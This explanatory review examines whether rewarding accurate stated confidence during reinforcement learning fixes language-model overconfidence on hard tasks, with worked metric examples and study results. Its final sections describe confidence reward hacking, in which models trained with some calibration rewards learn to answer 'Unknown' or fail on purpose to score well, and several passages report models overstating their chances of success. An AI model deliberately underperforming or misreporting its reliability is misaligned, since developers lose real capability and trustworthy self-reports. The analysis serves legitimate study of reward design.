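# Whether rewarding accurate self-assessment fixes overconfidence where models are least competent

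## The question and how self-assessment is measured

Language models can state the probability that their answer is right, but this number is often far too high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions whose answers draw on several passages of text. They then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts. The model got 12.4% right, and its stated confidence was always between 85% and 100%. It named Laurence C. Smith as the 2018 winner of the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award with 100% confidence, but the winner was Annick Bricaud.

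Models tend to be most overconfident on the tasks they fail most often. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models guess people's age at death. When a guess had to be within a year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. One proposed remedy is to reward models during training both for right answers and for stating a confidence that matches how often they are right. This usually helps on average across a benchmark, but the average can improve a good deal with little change on the questions a model mostly gets wrong, where a warning would be most useful. Does the remedy work on tasks beyond a model's ability, or mainly on tasks the model already handles?

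### What the model states and what training pays for

Verbalized confidence is the probability of being right that a model writes alongside its answer. Researchers need only a prompt to get it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models for their best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. A researcher with access to a model's internals can also compute the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. This measure depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer, although it looks more objective. When Kim and Kang scored the same answers in two contexts, the average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

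A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked for. The model in the SimpleQA test had no practice at stating confidence, so Damani and colleagues let it answer, appended a sentence announcing that thinking time had ended, and had it fill in a number from 0 to 100. To check whether rushing the model had made its ratings less accurate, they prompted the same model to write an analysis of its uncertainty first. Over six unfamiliar datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.39, a small improvement.

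Self-assessment also depends on when confidence is measured. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before it starts reasoning from its confidence after it has answered. If a model solves a certain problem in three attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should be 30%. Afterwards, there is a specific answer and its working to assess, so the right figure may be well above or below 30%. Most of the research on rewarding accurate self-assessment concerns confidence after the answer.

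The training behind the SimpleQA result rewarded only right answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is right and zero if it is not. A plainer name is "correctness-only training."

Much of this work uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores a model's attempts at a question relative to each other. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a typical set-up. The model makes 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each question. The algorithm takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes rollouts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16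 are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right rollout gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. If none is right, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a problem that *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes.

This reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it does nothing to reduce overconfidence. A wrong answer earns zero whether the model states 5% or 100% confidence, and admitting ignorance also earns zero.

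A calibration reward depends on the model's stated confidence as well as on whether its answer is right. The best-known version is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from Damani and colleagues. It scores an answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. A wrong answer earns −1 at 100% confidence and −0.0025 at 5%, so the model can still learn from sixteen wrong rollouts if their stated confidences differ.

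### Ten answers, scored by hand

There are several ways to score stated confidence, and they disagree in ways that matter a lot on hard tasks. The table shows three imaginary models that give the same ten invented answers, four right and six wrong, but state different confidence in them. The lower rows give the scores.

| Answer | Outcome | Varied confidence | Always 40% | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
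| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | right | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Overconfidence | | 0.24 | 0 | 0.60 |
| ECE (lower is better) | | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
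| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.186 | 0.240 | 0.600 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy, when that difference is positive. The varied model's confidences add up to 6.4, so they average 0.64. Its accuracy is 0.40, so its overconfidence is 0.24.

Calibration asks for more. It means agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence, so that of all the answers a model gives at 70%, about 70% should be right. The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $b$, and weights the gap by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

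$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|acc(b) - conf(b)|$$

With ten equal bins, each of the varied model's three confidence levels gets a bin to itself. At 0.9 all three answers are right, so the gap is 0.1 and its weight 3/10, which contributes 0.03. At 0.7 one answer in four is right, a gap of 0.45 with weight 4/10, for 0.18. At 0.3 none of the three is right, and the contribution is 0.09. The total is 0.30. It exceeds the overconfidence of 0.24 because the model is slightly underconfident at 0.9, and ECE counts errors in both directions without showing which is which. (Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately for this reason.)

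*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) warns that ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With three bins instead of ten, the answers at 0.7 and 0.9 confidence share a bin, their errors partly cancel, and the ECE of the same ten answers drops from 0.30 to 0.24.

The Brier score is the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, averaged over answers, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't require bins. For the varied model, the three right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each and the right answer at 0.7 adds 0.09. The three wrong answers at 0.7 add 0.49 each and the three wrong answers at 0.3 add 0.09 each. The total is 1.86 over ten answers, so the Brier score is 0.186.

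Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A tie counts as half, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). The varied model's four right and six wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each of the three right answers at 0.9 ranks above all six wrong ones, which gives 18. The right answer at 0.7 ranks above the three wrong ones at 0.3 and ties with the three at 0.7, which adds 4.5. The AUROC is 22.5 out of 24, or 0.94.

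The model that always states 40% has all its answers in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.4, so its calibration error is zero. But its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Every pair is a tie, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, the value for pure chance. By ECE this model is perfect and the varied model is poor. The varied model has the better Brier score, 0.186 against 0.240, because the Brier score gives some credit for telling right answers from wrong ones.

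The varied model's fault is also much easier to fix. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* that a confidence score can rank answers almost perfectly even when its numbers are off. Replacing the varied model's 0.9 with 1.0, 0.7 with 0.25 and 0.3 with 0 reduces its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.075 without changing the ranking. In practice, a developer would have to fit the new numbers on one set of answers, and they might not hold on the next. Relabelling of this kind doesn't help a model that states the same number every time.

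Real models can state nearly the same confidence for every answer, as in the constant columns. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a 2-billion-parameter model whose stated confidence on clear images fell almost entirely into one bin. Its ECE was low in most test conditions because it was nearly always confident and nearly always right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 for spotting errors, while an internal signal from the same model reached 0.92.

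The correctness-only model from the SimpleQA test belongs in the "always 100%" column. When confidence is always 1, ECE and the Brier score both equal the share of wrong answers, which was 0.876 on SimpleQA. Damani and colleagues measured 0.88 on both, with an AUROC of 0.50. The same model had an ECE of just 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. It still reported full confidence, and that confidence was no more informative, but the questions were easier and it got 90.8% of them right.

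Hard tasks create the opposite problem. A model that got 12.4% of SimpleQA questions right and gave 12.4% confidence for every answer would have an excellent ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.109, but its confidence would not help a user pick out the right answers. So when calibration training lowers the error on a hard set, as when RLCR brought ECE on SimpleQA down from 0.88 to 0.34, the model may have become less confident on all questions of that sort, or it may have become better at telling which of its answers are wrong. The first change is useful because it warns users not to rely on the model for such questions, but only the second shows up in AUROC. On tasks that a model always fails, AUROC is undefined because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. The correct confidence on those tasks is zero, so the only thing to measure is how close the model comes to it.

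### Three meanings of "least competent"

"The tasks where a model is least competent" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

"Where models are least competent" can mean hard tasks that are in the training set. Damani and colleagues made such tasks from 20,000 questions that come with supporting paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. After correctness-only training, the model was right on 46% of held-out questions of this kind. Rewarding accurate self-assessment has its best chance of fixing overconfidence on such tasks, because the model attempts the hard questions during training, a program grades the attempts, and the reward depends directly on the confidence the model states.

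"Least competent" can also refer to tasks that are harder than the training set, or unlike it. SimpleQA is both for a model trained to answer from supplied paragraphs. CommonsenseQA was just as unfamiliar to that model but gave it little trouble. Training never scored the model's confidence on either kind of task, so if its confidence is accurate there, that is because something it learned elsewhere carries over.

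Finally, some tasks can't be graded. *DeepSeek-R1* describes rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. For general requests, DeepSeek used reward models, networks that predict which reply people would prefer. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with longer use the model could start to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Predicting what people will like is a poor substitute for checking whether an answer is true, and for an open research problem or a long-range forecast, the right answer may not be known for years. Until it is known, developers can't calculate a calibration reward or any of the scores in the table above.

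### The case for the remedy

The argument that rewarding accurate self-assessment will fix overconfidence where models are weakest needs five premises.

1. The reward favours honest confidence: a model earns most by answering as well as it can and stating its true chance of being right.
2. The model has evidence of its own failures.
3. Training can find that evidence and tie the stated number to it.
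4. The skill carries over to tasks that are harder than the training tasks or unlike them.
5. The grades are right.

Each of these can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test, and the tests follow in that order.

The first premise rests partly on the mathematical result that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. This means the expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The result doesn't settle whether a model could score even better by deliberately getting a hard question wrong and saying so.

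The second premise is that something in the model's computation differs between the answers it gets right and the answers it gets wrong. Without such a difference, no reward can make it score better than the "always 40%" column. The difference could well be smallest on hard tasks, where a model may lack the knowledge it would need to recognize its mistake.

Even if the evidence exists, training may not make use of it. GRPO learns only from the responses a model produces, and models seldom report low confidence, so training has few chances to reward it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three models before any calibration training and found confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses.

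Grades can be wrong for ordinary reasons. Damani and colleagues include a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", and the grading rule requires an exact text match. Their RLCR-trained model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. That counts as wrong under this rule, so the calibration reward would have been higher if the model had been less confident.

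The importance of each premise depends on the tasks. For hard tasks inside the training set, carry-over to new kinds of task hardly matters, and the argument depends on the other four premises, which concern the reward, the model's evidence, the training and the grades. For harder or unfamiliar tasks, the argument needs all five. When nobody can grade the tasks, any improvement in self-assessment on them must come from carry-over, and nobody can use scores to check whether carry-over has worked.

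## Overconfidence grows as tasks get harder

Ordinary training usually produces a model that states too much confidence on hard tasks and sometimes too little on easy ones, and a calibration reward has to improve on that baseline. Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Most of the evidence in models comes from commercial systems, whose makers don't publish every detail of training. A few of these systems may have had some training in stating confidence, but together they give a fair picture of the baseline.

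### A test with adjustable difficulty

Michael and colleagues ran the most careful of these studies. They preregistered it, committing in advance to a set of analyses and to reporting the results. They tested six ordinary chat models and five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The six question sets covered true-or-false trivia, science, logic puzzles from the law school admission test, reading passages from the SAT, supplied answers for the models to judge, and guesses at people's age at death. Overall, the models' confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%.

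Some gaps are much larger than that nine-point average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was underconfident on the SAT questions, getting 98% right and stating 84% confidence. It got only 42% of the logic puzzles right but still stated 81% confidence, so its accuracy fell by 56 points and its confidence by three. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on the same puzzles, getting 97% right and stating 82% confidence. Overconfidence therefore depends on how hard a task is for the particular model.

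But logic puzzles and reading passages differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built the lifespan task, LifeEval. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables supply the actual probability. The researchers could therefore make the task harder by narrowing the margin and changing nothing else, without relying on anyone's opinion about which questions were difficult.

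With a 20-year margin, the models' average confidence was 80.5%, and their actual chance of being right was 92.0%. With the one-year margin mentioned earlier, the figures were 34.2% and 9.6%. The actual chance therefore fell by 82 percentage points, while confidence fell by 46, only a little more than half as much as it should have. The prompt stated the margin, so the models didn't have to discover that the task had become harder.

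Reasoning models did much better than chat models. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rises as the best achievable chance of being right falls. A slope of 0 means roughly that confidence falls as fast as that chance, and a slope of 1 that confidence doesn't change. The slope averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so the model stated about the same confidence regardless of that chance.

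Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from remembering the actual life tables. The researchers had a model check the written reasoning for knowledge of the tables, and it found strong signs in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two Claude models' slopes, 0.18 and 0.33, were still far below the chat models' average.

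### Coding agents

Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing 107 lines in four files on average. A second agent running the same model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the probability that it worked.

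Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its reviewer predicted 77%. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% against a predicted 73%, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% against a predicted 61%. The predictions barely distinguished working code from broken code, with AUROCs of 0.51, 0.58 and 0.55, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were even higher before any work began, averaging 99%.

All these tasks are hard, so they show how large the gap is on hard tasks but not how it changes with difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 simpler, short Python tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most could predict to some extent which tasks they would solve. Models with greater general ability weren't reliably less overconfident. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker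 to stronger Claude models but showed no trend in the Llama and GPT families.

Barkan and colleagues then moved to 500 longer software tasks and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. Most models' estimates didn't improve as they got to know the code. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models had clearly better discrimination at the end than at the start. Reasoning models were no better than the others, in contrast to the lifespan results. This may be because the difficulty of the lifespan task is clear from the question, whereas an agent has to discover that a repair is going wrong.

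Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall instead. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through its tasks to 17% at the three-quarter mark. Its real success rate was 27%, so it went from overconfident to mildly underconfident. The estimates fell more on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), and they became worse at distinguishing the two, with AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.52.

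Direct experience of failure has a limited effect too. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task. A contract paid a dollar for success and carried a dollar penalty for failure, and the tasks were chosen so that a model could solve about half. Models could see their earlier contracts and the outcomes of those they had accepted. By the ninth contract, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did learn to decline about half the contracts, which raised its profits, but it got no better at ranking the tasks by its chance of success.

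### Is it a Dunning-Kruger effect?

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the least skilled people overestimate their performance the most. Several researchers have looked for the same effect in models, and their results are suggestive but weaker than their papers' titles imply.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) describes a test of six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Models were most overconfident in the languages they did badly in, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were also more overconfident than GPT-4o. But the paper's correlations don't establish the effect. They relate accuracy to the difference between two confidence measures, the probability a model states and a score based on which of two questions it is more confident about.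 This difference doesn't measure overconfidence, and it was larger where the models performed better. The paper also gives identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and the six models, but six data points can't produce a p-value of 0.00000002.

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, asked four models 6,000 questions each. Their main example is Kimi K2, which was right 23.3% of the time with an average confidence of 95.7%. But Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a four-option test where blind guessing would get 25%, so the grading program probably misread many of its answers. They also report a standard deviation of 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence, but scores between 0 and 100 with its average of 86 can't have one above 35. Without Kimi K2, the results no longer show less accurate models being more overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro was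 the most accurate of the remaining three, at 80.9%, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy was wider than that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 75.4% right.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it used new yes-or-no reasoning questions, generated by algorithm, whose answers the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models overestimated their accuracy by 20 (OpenAI's o1) to 60 percentage points (GPT-3.5). Their stated confidence was very similar, so the weaker models were more overconfident mainly because they were wrong more often. People who answered a sample of the same questions got 66% right, about the same as GPT-4o, and estimated their accuracy at 70%.

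### What weak sensitivity to difficulty can explain

Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation for these results, one that doesn't require models to be especially blind to their own incompetence. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only through an imperfect signal. If confidence responds weakly to difficulty, overconfidence has to be greatest where accuracy is lowest. For example, suppose that a model's stated confidence is always 35% plus half its actual chance of being right. When that chance is 90%, the model states 80% and is underconfident by 10 points, but when the chance is 20%, it states 45% and is overconfident by 25 points.

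| Actual chance of being right | Stated confidence | Confidence minus actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| 10% | 40% | +30 points |

The same rule produces every row, and the model's confidence is as informative about its chances of success on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. It ranks the tasks perfectly. A developer who knew the rule could calculate the actual success rate for every task by subtracting 35 from the model's stated confidence and doubling the result.

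Random error in the signal has a similar effect. In the extreme case, a model can't tell easy questions from hard ones at all. It might get 95% of the easy questions right and 45% of the hard ones on a test with equal numbers of each. If it always states 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on the whole test, but 25 points overconfident on the hard half and 25 points underconfident on the easy half.

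The way researchers select hard questions can further widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and reports 50% confidence each time, assesses itself perfectly. But if researchers label the questions it missed as "hard", they will find 50% confidence and 0% accuracy on the hard set. LifeEval avoids this problem because life tables determine the difficulty before any model answers.

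If models had a real deficit in self-knowledge, their confidence would become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as tasks got harder, and AUROC would fall towards 0.5. A correction fitted on easier tasks would then fail on the hard ones, because confidence would no longer contain the information the correction needs. Researchers could test for this by giving one model many attempts at each task, using half of the attempts to sort the tasks by difficulty, and measuring discrimination on the other half. A low AUROC on a single hard test isn't enough evidence, because if a model has the same 10% chance on every task, no estimate made before it starts can separate its successes from its failures better than chance.

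The existing evidence is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' data, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, and about 5 points for people. Random error alone can't explain the models' figure, because it would make accuracy vary less than confidence, which is the pattern seen in people. A squeezed scale would produce the models' figure, and in the table above the ratio is 10 to 20. Sun and colleagues interpret the figure as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect and argue that a model has no way to detect what its training data lacked. But a small dip in confidence that accompanies a large fall in accuracy is a useful warning if users know how to interpret it.

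A squeezed scale describes the coding agents less well, because their confidence after finishing the work barely distinguished successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct. In one case, the code was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra field. The ordinary reviewer found the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would leave the field out and gave it 25%, and the code failed.

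Over all 100 tasks, the new instruction reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. But its estimates fell by 11 points for working code and 12 for broken code, so they were lower with little improvement in separating the two. Refitting the original estimates to the observed success rate reduced the error to 0.01. Because those estimates barely distinguished working code from broken code (AUROC 0.58), refitting put nearly all of them close to the 35% average. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on broken code than on working code, by 16 points against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5. That suggests the model had evidence of failure that the ordinary prompt didn't draw out, but Kaddour and colleagues tested too few tasks to rule out chance.

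The narrow range of confidence that models report therefore largely explains why overconfidence grows with difficulty on question-and-answer tests, but it may not explain the same pattern in agents. The difference matters because a calibration reward could fairly easily teach models to use a wider range, but could not supply evidence they lack.

### What ordinary training does to confidence

Training on human preferences partly explains why confidence is so high to begin with, which weak sensitivity to difficulty doesn't explain. Usually, people choose between pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two models before and after preference training. Stated confidence on CommonsenseQA was spread over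 much of a 0-to-10 scale before the training and bunched near the top afterwards.

They traced this to the reward models. They took replies from a standard test set, made two copies of each, and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. One reward model, ArmoRM, rated the high-confidence copy higher for 2,884 of the 2,973 replies that people had favoured. It did the same for 2,598 of the 2,972 replies that people had rejected, though low confidence would have been more fitting for those.

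The bias was strong enough to outweigh the quality of the replies. ArmoRM picked the better of two replies 92% of the time when neither had a confidence score, but only 41% of the time when the better reply had a low score and the worse one had a high score. Training data for reward models seldom contain explicit confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so ArmoRM probably didn't learn the bias from examples that included them. The bias could have come from a general human preference for an assured tone.

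Correctness-only training seems to preserve overconfidence more than it creates it. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 with GRPO. They measured the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, not the confidence it stated in words. This probability was close to 1 for most questions both before and after training. The smallest model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 67.5% to 73.7%, and its calibration error fell from 0.30 to 0.24. Nearly all of the fall in calibration error came from the model answering more questions correctly while its confidence stayed close to 1.

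Such a model has already stated the answer in its reasoning before it writes the letter, so the letter is almost certain to follow, no matter how doubtful the reasoning was. When Yaldiz and colleagues instead trained the smallest model to give the right letter directly, without reasoning, its calibration error fell to 0.07, but its accuracy rose much less, to 68.6%.

Training that rewards only correct answers can still make a model sound more certain, because it teaches the model to guess. Saying "I don't know" gets no reward, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets more reward on average.

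### Frontier models on a very hard test

Most of these studies tested models that are now outdated. For newer models, the main source of calibration figures is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety. Models answer each question and state their confidence. Scale AI's calibration error resembles ECE but takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more.

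The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from 18 February 2026. The table's last column adds each model's share of wrong answers, which is roughly the calibration error the model would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
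| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

The weakest models have the largest calibration errors, as the hard-easy effect predicts. Much of the improvement further up the table comes from answering more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most questions right, but its calibration error was only four points lower than an always-certain model's. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were about 20 points lower, so they had reduced their confidence considerably more, though not nearly enough.

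The test probably exaggerates overconfidence somewhat. Scale AI accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models of the time had failed them, and this selection affects the older models most. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers were wrong, and the test's own team partly replicated the finding. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and counts as overconfident.

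Newer models are more accurate but not always more cautious. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that when the model has no sources to consult, it declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, at 61.4%. A model that accurate would have a calibration error of about 39%, lower than any in the table, even if it always stated 100% confidence.

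## Giving up on hard questions to look calibrated

A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence, but on its own it doesn't favour a good answer over one that is sure to be wrong. If a model replies "Unknown" to a question that has an answer, the grader will mark the reply wrong, so stating 0% confidence in it is perfectly calibrated and gives a Brier score of zero, the best possible. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call it confidence reward hacking when a model gives a wrong answer or none, states low confidence, and earns the reward meant for accurate self-assessment.

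The model doesn't have to intend any of this, because training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely, and on a hard question giving up can score higher than trying. Damani and colleagues proved that RLCR never makes giving up the better choice for a model that states its confidence honestly, but on hard questions the advantage of trying is small.

### What an honest attempt is worth

Suppose a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the model states exactly that confidence. RLCR pays $1-(1-p)^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong, so the average reward is

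$$p\,[1-(1-p)^2] - (1-p)\,p^2 = p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the Brier score that remains even when confidence is accurate, because the outcome is still uncertain. If a developer doubles the Brier term to push harder for calibration, the best average reward becomes $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Giving up with 0% confidence earns 0 under either reward. With the doubled term, a model therefore earns more by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

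The table gives the best average reward for an honest attempt. Its last column replaces the Brier term with log loss, a proper scoring rule that adds the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Giving up earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | Doubled Brier term | Correctness plus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
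| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for one question. Six attempt an answer at 30% confidence, and two of those are right. The other two rollouts say "Unknown" at 0% confidence, which earns 0. Under RLCR, each right attempt earns 0.51 and each wrong one −0.09, so the attempts average 0.11 and training favours attempting an answer. If the Brier term is doubled, each right attempt earns only 0.02 and each wrong one −0.18, so the attempts average −0.11 and training makes "Unknown" more likely.

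RLCR rewards a real attempt more than giving up, but at a 10% chance of success the difference is only 0.01, compared with 0.10 under correctness-only training. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward under RLCR, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Correctness-only training adds 0.10 in both cases. RLCR therefore rewards progress less than correctness-only training does on questions the model usually fails, and more on questions it usually gets right.

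The model gets even that 0.01 only if it states its confidence honestly. If it states confidence $q$ instead of $p$, its average reward under RLCR is $p^2-(q-p)^2$, which is negative once $q$ is more than twice $p$. Models start training far beyond that point. On the hardest questions in one of Tan and colleagues' datasets, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they used was right 12% of the time before reinforcement learning and stated about 72% confidence on average. RLCR's reward for those answers would have averaged −0.41, so giving up would have been a large improvement. Lowering the model's stated confidence to 12% would have been better than giving up, but only by about 0.01.

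### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues write a reward as $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. They call the reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions.

1. Interpretability: $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, so confidence helps when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.
2. Proper scoring: for any chance $p$ of being right, the average reward $pf(c)+(1-p)g(c)$ is highest at $c=p$ and nowhere else.
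3. Best effort: the average reward for an honest model, $pf(p)+(1-p)g(p)$, always rises with $p$.

The best-effort condition is what rules out hacking. A model can always lower its chance of being right, for example by mixing in gibberish, but it can't raise the chance at will. If the best reward fell anywhere as $p$ rose, a model on the falling stretch could earn more by sabotaging some of its answers and reporting the lower chance honestly. (Interpretability turns out to follow from the other conditions, so a developer needn't check it separately.)

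Let $f(p)$ and $g(p)$ be the rewards for right and wrong answers at stated confidence $p$. Under a proper scoring rule, the best expected reward changes with the probability $p$ of being right at a rate of $f(p)-g(p)$. A simple test is therefore whether a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. RLCR just passes, because both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term makes it fail, because a right answer then earns −1 and a wrong one 0. Log loss also fails, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Correctness-only training passes a weaker version of the conditions that allows stated confidence to have no effect on the reward.

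### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 model with these rewards on HotpotQA-Modified, their version of Damani and colleagues' question set with missing passages. Easy questions came with both passages needed for the answer, medium questions with one, and hard questions with neither. They also used DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of right answers after training.

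| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63 | 43 | 21 | 53 | 39 | 42 |
| RLCR | 63 | 42 | 20 | 51 | 38 | 40 |
| Doubled Brier term | 53 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log loss | 20 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

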